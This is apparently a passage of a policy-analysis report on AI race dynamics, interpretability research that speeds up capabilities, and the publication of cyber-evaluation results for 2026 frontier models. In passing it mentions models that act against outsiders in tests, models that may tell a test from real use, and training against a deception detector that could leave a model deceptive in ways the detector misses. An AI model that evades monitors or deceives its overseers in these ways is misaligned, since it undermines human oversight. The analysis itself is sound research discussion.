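Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

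where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead in performance wins. If *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of pure luck. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

This changes the conclusion about publication. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which has an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous in races more decisive than that. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, however decisive the race.

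Revealing capabilities makes a race safer when states learn that they are far apart, because the one behind has little reason to gamble and the one in front can be careful without losing its lead. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But when states learn that they are close, each may cut corners to gain a small edge.

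How dangerous it is to learn that a race is close depends on decisiveness, *m*. Suppose two rivals with an enmity of 1 know that they are exactly level. If one lowers its safety level, *s*, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4, which raises its expected payoff by ε*sm*/4. Because it already had an even chance of winning, the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/*m*, so the risk of disaster is 80% when *m* is 10 and 50% when it is 4. When *m* is 2 or less, both rivals take full precautions even though they are level, because cutting corners improves their chances of winning too little.

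States with only private information respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness. The stronger state usually has a comfortable lead that it can't see, so adding a little luck hardly changes its chances. As decisiveness falls, races that everyone knows to be close therefore become safer much faster than races with only private information. Beyond some point, revealing wide gaps helps more than revealing narrow ones hurts.

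Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information might have prevented the rush if it had come earlier. In the case of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, information sped up the race. After its launch in October 1957, the Americans knew they were slightly behind in a close race, and they hurried to launch a satellite of their own the following January.

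These cases illustrate the two effects, but they are weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose them to fit it. Also, the danger in the missile race came largely from how many missiles each side had, whereas the model is about how carelessly people build a new technology.

### Learning how dangerous the technology is

In both models, everyone knows exactly how much risk remains at a given safety level. Real developers don't, but they can learn about it from evaluations. A developer can use information about capability to judge where it stands in the race, and information about danger to judge what could happen if it wins carelessly. A single test may supply both. AISI's network test showed rivals how capable OpenAI's models were, and showed everyone how much damage such models might do.

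Learning that a technology is more dangerous than expected generally gives people a reason to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause development. It sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of the AI, *C*, on the same scale. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows a disaster to be far worse than a rival's victory.

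Their model also includes technological uncertainty, σ, or doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, more uncertainty has the same effect as less decisiveness, because both make a lead in capability less likely to bring victory. The formulas give these results for two equally capable states when the loser of the race gets nothing.

| Technological uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
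|---|---|---|
| Low (σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Greater uncertainty therefore makes a moratorium easier to sustain. For values of *C* between the two columns, both pausing and racing are stable outcomes, and the states need enough trust to reach the safer one. Research that made the route to superintelligence clearer could make a pause harder to sustain, while research showing that losing control would be worse than governments had assumed could make it easier. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture that uncertainty about which state is ahead would help sustain a moratorium, but they did not model this.

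Good news about a technology's safety can increase the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that making a risky technology safer can lead competitors to take more risk with it, which may cancel out or even outweigh the improvement. This effect, called risk compensation, arises when competitors are not yet deploying their riskiest technologies.

For example, suppose a team can choose between two designs. A cautious design wins the race half the time, and 2% of its wins end in disaster. A powerful design wins 60% of the time, but 30% of its wins end in disaster. If the team cares only about winning safely, it will choose the cautious design, because its chance of a safe win is 49%, compared with 42% for the powerful one.

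Now suppose safety researchers halve the powerful design's risk to 15%. It now gives the team a 51% chance of winning safely, so the team switches to it. The risk that a win by this team ends in disaster rises from 2% to 15%. The researchers would have to cut the powerful design's risk below 2% to make a win safer than it was at the start. If the team had been using the powerful design all along, any reduction in its risk would have made a win safer.

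Interpretability could have a similar effect without making a model safer. If researchers found convincing evidence that a powerful model was not deceptive, a developer that had been holding it back might deploy it. The developer may be right to do so by its own standards, since it now has better evidence. But people who gain little from the deployment would face a new risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that close races are not always the most dangerous. When competitors are very hostile to each other and the one behind is fairly capable, it may deploy a risky technology because it sees no other way to win. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the shared risk falls. When the competitors are only moderately hostile or the one behind is much weaker, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up.

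### Which assumptions fit AI developers in 2026

Large AI developers are no longer ignorant of their own capabilities because they test their models constantly, though nobody knows how far any of them is from building superintelligence. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could still argue that total ignorance was close to the state of AI research, since teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers are unlikely to stop testing, so the practical question is how much of what they learn they should share.

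The answer depends heavily on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. If AI automates AI research, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect, a small lead could grow quickly and settle the race, so revealing that two developers are close would be riskier. The gradual progress that Kapoor and Narayanan expect would give developers who fall behind time to recover, which favours openness. Both groups support transparency, but this model gives the first group a reason to make an exception.

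The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits poorly with tests in 2026 in which AI models from more than one company acted against outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied a version in which the loser's precautions count. In that version, each side takes fewer precautions because it gets less of the benefit from its own, and the overall risk rises whatever the two sides know about each other.

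In the models, each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, they can keep pace with safety research without any agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and a firm may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't.

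That threat works only if the rival notices in time. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm could speed up in secret and build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of risk, restraint breaks down if the delay before a model becomes public is too long. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by reporting on internal progress. In this setting, knowing a rival's capabilities makes the race safer because each firm can check that the other is holding back.

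However, faster information does not always help. In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that would never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the average delay has these effects:

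- If it is longer than about 2.3 years, both firms may stop at once, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long.
- If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, both firms race until disaster strikes. Each would rather wait for proof than stop first.
- If it is shorter than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

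Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers for illustration, so the exact delays mean little. But the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could undo an informal understanding between developers who barely trust each other, even if a large improvement would have strengthened it.

### What developers have done

There is little direct evidence on how developers respond to information about their rivals. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published capabilities results but kept investing significantly in safety research. They take this as a sign that the original model overstates the danger of openness. The laboratories' behavior fits their own model, in which luck makes skimping on safety less attractive, but the laboratories may also have wanted to protect their reputations. Emery-Xu, Park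 and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their rivals did the same, according to *Racing to Ruin*, and Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September Amodei called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. These statements suggest that the leaders see the race as a coordination problem. But a leader who intended to keep racing would also have good reason to say this, so the statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do.

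*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe option, and position in the race also mattered. Players could keep choosing the unsafe option even when it carried a substantial risk for them. This supports the idea that people react to what they learn about rivals, and suggests that evidence of a rival's caution might encourage them to be cautious too.

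In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a similar game, in which unsafe development is 50% faster in each round but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. The models played more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human participants. In that game, too, an accident ruins only the company that took the risk. If an accident would also harm rivals and the public, the developer bears a smaller share of the harm, so such experiments may understate how much risk it would take.

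The clearest recent change in a developer's conduct, OpenAI's extra caution after the Hugging Face break-in, followed information about danger. However, Zhu documented developers weakening their safety frameworks, as one would expect if competition were eroding precautions. The frameworks do not show whether developers weakened them because they had learned how close their rivals were.

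## Does interpretability research speed up AI capabilities as well as safety?

Developers can use research into how models work to build more powerful ones, even if the researchers only wanted to make AI safer. This is called capability spillover, and it can speed up a race between developers. Good's theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes a fixed set of options, and a published finding gives every developer new ones.

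### From induction heads to new designs

The best-documented case began with a safety project at Anthropic. Most language models are Transformers, a design built around attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text when it predicts the next word or word fragment (token). Each Transformer has many attention heads, which draw on the text in different ways. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. It does this together with a head in an earlier layer:

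1. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token whose record matches, and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which raises the probability that the model will output it.

The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and make the model more likely to predict it next.

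In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it gets further into a text. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggested that most of this ability might come from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Removing these heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The researchers hoped that reverse-engineering models would help to fix safety problems, and noted that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text.

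Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used these ideas in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, an alternative to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size. They need much less computation for long texts, but they had been worse at language.

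To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In one, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to give the number paired with a letter. Existing state space models did badly, apparently because they couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens. The new design, H3, adds these abilities by combining two state space models. One stores recent tokens, and the other can retain a token for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies their outputs by signals from the input, which lets it compare tokens.

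The table gives accuracy on the marker task for tiny two-layer models and perplexity on web text for larger models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Marker task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
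| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with Transformers, and the version with two attention layers beat them. But interpretability doesn't explain all of the improvement. With two attention layers added, an older design did almost as well as H3. Better results on the two tasks also didn't always mean better results on web text, where S4D did worse than Gated State Spaces despite beating it on both tasks. The task with pairs came from a 2016 paper on a different subject. A version of H3 with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer, but that speed came from the state space approach, which was older than the work on induction heads.

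In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used harder versions of the tasks to work out which properties of attention a replacement should keep. Their design, Hyena, matched the perplexity of a Transformer with 335 million parameters with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its core operation ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

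### What became of H3 and Hyena

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, simplified H3's design and again used induction as a guide. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size. But Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (March 2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, reported that designs mixing attention with state space models or similar methods had struggled to replace Transformers as the standard for language. These hybrids were generally slower at the text lengths common in training. On very long texts they needed less compute, but their quality fell far short of attention's.

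Ku and colleagues developed a successor to Hyena that, with 40 billion parameters, trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as optimised Transformers. A smaller version predicted DNA sequences better than a design built only from attention. This successor is the basis of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all domains of life and published in Nature in 2026 (AZoLifeSciences, *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life*, 2026). *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes further experiments with mixed Transformer and Hyena models of DNA.

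Interpretability research did contribute to AI capabilities, but it helped models of DNA more than chatbots. Whether that is good depends partly on whether one gives more weight to new medicines or to the risk of engineered pathogens.

### A list of successes that worries some people

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, defends the field against the charge that it never improves anything. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he lists cases in which it did:

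- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to build one of the best classifiers of the time.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and a later design called BASED.
- Causal abstraction, a method for matching a model's computations to a simpler causal description, improved researchers' ability to steer language models from the inside.
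- Work on register tokens, extra tokens that carry no part of the image, improved Transformers that process images.

Potts also cites research on how Transformers track word order, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. Those context windows are a far bigger advance than H3, but he calls the research interpretability only "in a broad sense". Developers do much of this kind of analysis anyway, so safety researchers would hardly have prevented the advance by holding back.

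Potts is much less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety, where he thinks gains have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and careful software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the model. Potts remains optimistic about the long run, but someone who fears faster AI progress could cite his essay as evidence that interpretability has so far helped capabilities more than safety.

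### The case that the field does more harm than good

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post from September 2023, concluded that the H3 and Hyena architectures would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but that they showed the worry about interpretability speeding up capabilities was justified. One commenter argued that interpretability as a whole was "net-bad". Capabilities work is easier and has more people, so capabilities researchers will usually be the first to use a general insight, even if it is equally useful for safety.

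Capability researchers also have clearer targets than safety researchers. A developer can quickly measure whether a change made a model faster, but has no comparable way to measure whether it made the model safer. For example, interpretability researchers use a technique called the logit lens to read a model's provisional prediction partway through its computation. A very similar method speeds up models by letting them stop computing once that prediction is good enough.

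Past effects may also be a poor guide to future ones. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) found in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that interpretability had contributed to very few capability gains. But they thought it would probably become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety, so its effect might have been small only because the tools were still weak. One researcher they consulted thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected anyone who understood models that well to see how to make them far more powerful.

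Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, good or bad. Someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

### Replies

Defenders of the field can point out that H3 didn't displace the Transformer. Another commenter on the case study knew of other capability papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to the best models. The commenter thought that nearly every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks stops helping once developers scale up the networks. Potts replies that interpretability findings needn't lead to extra structure, and that better ways of tracking word order made scaling easier. This reply supports the claim that interpretability is useful, but it also weakens the case that its contributions to capabilities don't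 last.

A better reply accepts that capability work is easier but argues that an insight may still help alignment more. If capability work is easy because there are many ways to make a model more powerful, one more way adds little, whereas a first workable approach to alignment could help a great deal if nobody has one yet. Which field gains more from an insight therefore depends partly on how much each could have achieved without it, not only on how many people work in each.

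Openness also brings people into the field. Hobbhahn and Chan note that publication lets newcomers build on existing work, exposes mistakes and gives academics the credit their careers depend on. A commenter on their post, whose colleagues regularly published capability papers, thought it would be progress if those colleagues switched to interpretability, even if their new work helped both capabilities and safety. Another commenter replied that people who work on capabilities will give the most prestige to whatever speeds up their own work, so researchers who seek their approval may drift toward work that advances capabilities.

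Finally, general understanding may reveal problems that nobody knew to look for. This is a good reason to do some exploratory research, but it is hard to weigh against the risk of spillover because nobody can say in advance how many such problems there are.

### When is a project worth it?

A project is good on a given view if its safety gain, weighted by that view, exceeds the weighted harm from faster capabilities. In symbols, let *S* be the amount by which it improves safety and *C* the amount by which it speeds up capabilities. If the view gives a weight *a* to each unit of safety and counts each unit of speed as a harm of *b*, the condition is

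*aS* > *bC*.

Hobbhahn and Chan say that the decision to publish depends mainly on how much a piece of work helps alignment compared with capabilities. But people who agree on that ratio can still disagree about how much to value each effect. Someone who welcomes faster AI progress counts the capabilities spillover as a benefit, so they can consider a project good even if it does nothing for safety.

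Suppose everyone agrees on the following facts. A project directly lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 2 in a million. It also brings powerful AI forward by one day, and the lost day of preparation raises that chance by 10 in a million. If all goes well, powerful AI will save 100,000 lives a day by curing diseases. Eight billion people are alive. One person counts only their lives, while another also counts 8 billion future people who would never exist after a catastrophe. Measured in expected lives, they judge the project like this:

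| Whose lives count | Safety gain | Effect of faster capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | +16,000 | 100,000 − 80,000 = +20,000 | +36,000 |
| People alive now and 8 billion future people | +32,000 | 100,000 − 160,000 = −60,000 | −28,000 |

The first person should support the project and the second should oppose it, although they agree about everything that will happen. The second person should support it only if it directly lowers the risk by at least 3.75 in a million. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. In the debate over Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, while another thought the proposed norms would do more harm than good.

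### Commercial use and training

By 2025, some of the field's main backers had commercial reasons to use interpretability to improve models. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. He urged researchers to achieve more "concrete wins" in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety". Arc Institute's *Evo 2* lists Goodfire among the collaborators on the DNA model, whose design draws partly on the work on induction heads. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic also has commercial hopes for the research. If customers and investors pay for better models, researchers will look for capability gains on purpose, and the effects may be larger than the small ones seen up to 2023.

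Developers can also use interpretability to steer training, by rewarding or penalising what happens inside a model as well as its outputs. Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that this could easily boost both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers should practise it to see whether it works. But he warned it might break the tools and make failures subtler. If a developer trains a model until a deception detector stops reacting, the model may have become honest, or deceptive in a way the detector misses. For the same reason, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve. If training ruins a detector that people continue to trust, the project may fail even for those who welcome faster progress, because *S* becomes negative.

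### Choosing safer questions

One proposed remedy is to study things that matter mainly for safety. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) think it much safer to work out what an AI values than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to make it plan better. They also prefer explanations meant for people to ones that an AI could use to improve itself. Hobbhahn and Chan think methods that only detect something in a model are less risky than fundamental insights into how networks work.

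These rules of thumb are sensible, but their categories overlap. A company that can find and adjust a model's values can also make the model follow instructions better, which improves the product. Targeted research may also miss the unexpected problems that exploratory research is supposed to find. The rules would probably have discouraged the work on induction heads, which set out to explain a general ability, and so prevented both its contribution to H3 and whatever it taught safety researchers.

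Mckernon and Shovelain add that if cautious researchers leave the field, commercial ones may carry on less carefully. They suspect commercial researchers already far outnumber cautious ones, in which case a few departures would change little.

### Sharing findings with fewer people

Hobbhahn and Chan propose matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would first show work with high potential for spillover into capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish low-risk work widely. They could post work between these extremes on forums where many readers care about alignment. Waiting to publish has some value because nobody can reliably withdraw a finding from the internet. Nate Soares, who favours a stronger version, would ideally create a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other and promised not to use them for capabilities.

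Nanda opposes secrecy because he thinks it would stunt a field that is still far from good enough. He would rather researchers avoid projects that would do harm if published. Stephen Casper, who also gave Hobbhahn and Chan his opinion, agrees that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. But researchers can follow this advice only if they recognise the danger before they start, and little in the work on induction heads suggested that it would help to inspire a new architecture.

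The H3 case also suggests that secrets of this kind would be hard to keep. Fu and colleagues needed the idea that recalling what followed an earlier token is important, not Anthropic's code or models. That idea fits in a sentence, and someone could easily mention it by accident in conversation.

Restricted sharing works worst when the trusted organisations build powerful AI themselves. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was the biggest publisher of interpretability research and had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. If such a company kept its findings private, its own engineers could still use them, but outside researchers and regulators could not learn from or check them. To prevent spillover, the company would also have to keep the findings from its own capability teams, at some commercial cost.

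## Who gains when evaluation results are published?

Interpretability findings are useful mainly to people who build or study AI models. Evaluation results also reach hospitals, ministries and criminals, who may act on them. Good's theorem implies that each can expect to choose better by their own standards if nobody else's behaviour changes. But a criminal's better choice usually harms someone else, so the effect of publication depends on who can use which parts of the results.

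### Kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the original race model, classified the harms that true information can do in *Information Hazards* (2011). Much of his typology has little to do with AI tests, but these types fit them well:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. In a cyber evaluation, the equivalent is a working method for breaking into software that companies use.
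- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. Proof that something can be done is often enough, because people try harder to solve a problem once they know it has a solution. A developer who hears that a rival's model has taken over a hardened network learns that such a model is possible.
- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out something that people could already have known. Criminals have many possible methods to choose from, and official alarm about one of them suggests that it is worth trying.

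An evaluator who leaves out the technical details reduces the data hazard but not the idea and attention hazards, since a headline alone can spread an idea or attract attention.

### What an evaluator can release

Evaluators can publish the headline result, the test tasks, the elicitation method (how they got the best performance out of the model) and step-by-step transcripts of what the model did.

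| Material | Protective uses | Harmful or competitive uses |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Security teams and governments can judge how urgent a threat is | Criminals can judge whether an attack is worth trying, and rival developers learn what is possible |
| Test tasks | Other evaluators can repeat or criticise the test | Developers can train on the tasks, which makes later scores misleading |
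| Elicitation method | Evaluators can avoid underestimating other models | Criminals and developers can get more out of the models they have |
| Transcripts | Researchers can check for cheating, and engineers can fix the weaknesses | Criminals can copy the steps that worked |

ARC Evals released only some of this in August 2023, when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had built from the models, and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that ARC Evals should eventually share much more of this material.

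Evaluators can find it hard to publish a meaningful result without disclosing some of their method. A model's score can depend heavily on its tools, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, so readers can't tell what a low score means unless they know which tools the testers used. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it disclosed that the model had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and that performance was still improving at that limit. Defenders can infer from this that the score understates the danger, but attackers can also see that a larger budget would help them.

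### Advice that attackers can also read

Mattsson and colleagues asked whether an AI can help defenders without helping attackers if both can read its advice. An institute that publishes evaluation reports for everyone has a similar problem, but the paper's results apply only by analogy because reports aren't quite the same as advice.

Suppose a defender can guard either a payroll system or a website, and an attacker chooses one of them to attack. If the attacker chooses the unguarded one, the defender loses 3 for the payroll system or 1 for the website, and he gains whatever she loses. If she guards each half the time, he can always attack the payroll system, and she loses 1.5 on average. Her best strategy is to choose at random, guarding the payroll system with 75% probability. Her average loss is then 0.75 whichever one he attacks.

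With thousands of systems to protect, she may be unable to work out her best strategy, so an AI works it out and publishes it. This also gives the attacker most of what he needs to find his own best strategy. He can see which targets are still worth attacking, and he can then find out how often to attack each one by solving a set of linear equations. (In the small example, he should attack the payroll system a quarter of the time.)

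Theorem 2 in the paper by Mattsson and colleagues generalises this to almost all two-player zero-sum games. An AI can't meet all of these conditions at once:

1. It tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy in every game.
2. In at least one game, it doesn't tell the attacker enough to work out his.
3. It gives both of them the same advice, with everything they need to interpret it.

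The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. The conflict comes from the advice only if the attacker couldn't have found his best strategy without it. That requires some problems to be fundamentally harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but have not proved in the form the theorem needs.

Equipping the attacker doesn't necessarily make the defender worse off. In the example, the defender's average loss falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the attacker can't raise it while she follows the advice. So public advice can be worth giving to a defender who was doing badly without it.

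In other games, publishing the information cancels out its benefit. Proposition 5 describes two players who each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and who share it if they both find it. If neither knows where it is, each gets 1/2 on average. If only one player, the defender, knows, she always finds it and shares it half the time, so she gets 3/4 on average. If both know, they always share it, and she gets 1/2 again. Publishing the location of a flaw in widely used software may have a similar effect, if attackers can exploit the flaw as quickly as defenders can fix it.

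Partial disclosure can do better. The game in Proposition 6 has four equally likely states. In two, only the defender's choice matters, and she gets 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. In the other two, only the attacker's choice matters, and the defender gets 0 if he chooses correctly and 1 otherwise. Without information, each player is right half the time.

| What the AI publishes | Her payoff when her choice matters | Her payoff when his choice matters | Her average payoff |
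|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The true state, always | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The true state, only when her choice matters | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the AI is silent, the attacker knows that his choice matters but still has to guess. The AI has no reason to break this rule once it knows the state, so the rule needs no binding commitment, unlike the promises of silence in the researchers' other games.

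An institute that followed this policy would publish advice such as "take systems offline if nobody can patch them" and withhold working attack methods. Much of what it knows would be harder to classify, because both attackers and defenders could use it. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public disclosure policy can be computationally intractable, even in a restricted class of security games with known payoffs.

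### Christiano's estimate

Christiano's 2023 post contains a rough estimate of the overall balance. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were 5 to 10 times the costs of speeding up AI progress. He thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, for these reasons:

- Developers who underestimate their models are likely to spend too little on precautions.
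- Governments respond largely to what AI systems can do, so they need to know about dangerous capabilities.
- Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes, for instance, that its model can't tell a test from real use.

He expected the harm to be fairly small. The people who do most to speed up AI already work with the models and learn little from published results, whereas outsiders learn a lot. Progress also depends on many other things, including chips, funding and trained researchers.

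Christiano also thought that faster progress now would be partly offset by slower progress later, because it would use up easy improvements. For agents built from language models, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow later progress by half a day. He thought an extra day would be at least twice as valuable once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could study the real dangers and governments would take them more seriously.

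Suppose a fraction *k* of each lost day is regained later, and a later day is worth *m* times as much as a day now. Speeding up by one day then has a net value of *km* − 1. With Christiano's guesses of *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 2, the gain and loss cancel. If *k* were 0.1 and *m* were still 2, the net value would be −0.8. Christiano was open to values of *k* between 0 and 0.9, so he described himself as ambivalent about this kind of acceleration.

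Events since 2023 support his view that people underestimate AI. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did, including GPT-6 Astra. An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluations used different targets, and AISI's configuration error helped the models, so the results don't strictly conflict. But someone who had read only the earlier evaluation could easily have been too relaxed.

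Governments have also used published results. In an open letter, the UK government told business leaders to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. The Record reported that the letter cited AISI's finding that Mythos was better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on AISI's research when he called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He wanted developers to be open about risks and independent experts to check how they manage them. However, he was speaking just after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and the attack may have influenced him more than the research did.

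Developers have responded to dangerous results too. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because of the model's performance in early tests, and it tightened its safeguards partly for this reason. But OpenAI already had those results, so this is evidence that developers should run tests, not that anyone has to publish the results.

Christiano's ratio is a poor guide to publication in late 2026. In 2023 he could expect most of the valuable days to come later, but AI systems are now much more powerful, and there may be little time left to make up for a lost day. He was also writing mainly about the risk of an AI takeover. His ratio included the harm from acceleration but not the help that published results might give criminals, who now use AI much more. According to ITPro, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports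 of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

### When danger scores become a ranking

A high score on a hacking test is a warning, but it is also evidence of technical skill, which AI companies sell. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presented AISI's results for one OpenAI model as a ranking. GPT-5.5 came first on expert-level tasks with an average pass rate of 71.4%, followed by Mythos Preview (68.6%), GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). OpenAI listed a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, among GPT-6 Astra's achievements when it launched the model.

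Christiano accepted that published results could lead people to invest more if they had been underestimating the models. A ranking could also encourage developers to compete for the top place. Knowing how close they are to one another could make a race more or less dangerous.

The two examples are only weak evidence that this is happening. They show that journalists and companies treat results about danger as signs of quality, but not that investors spent more because of them. OpenAI could advertise its ExploitBench score whether or not AISI published anything. AISI could make its results less useful for marketing by reporting only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, but a security team deciding which models to guard against would then learn less.

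### What AISI published in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a blog post and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short the twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, about two and a half times the median for GPT-6.2 Astra.

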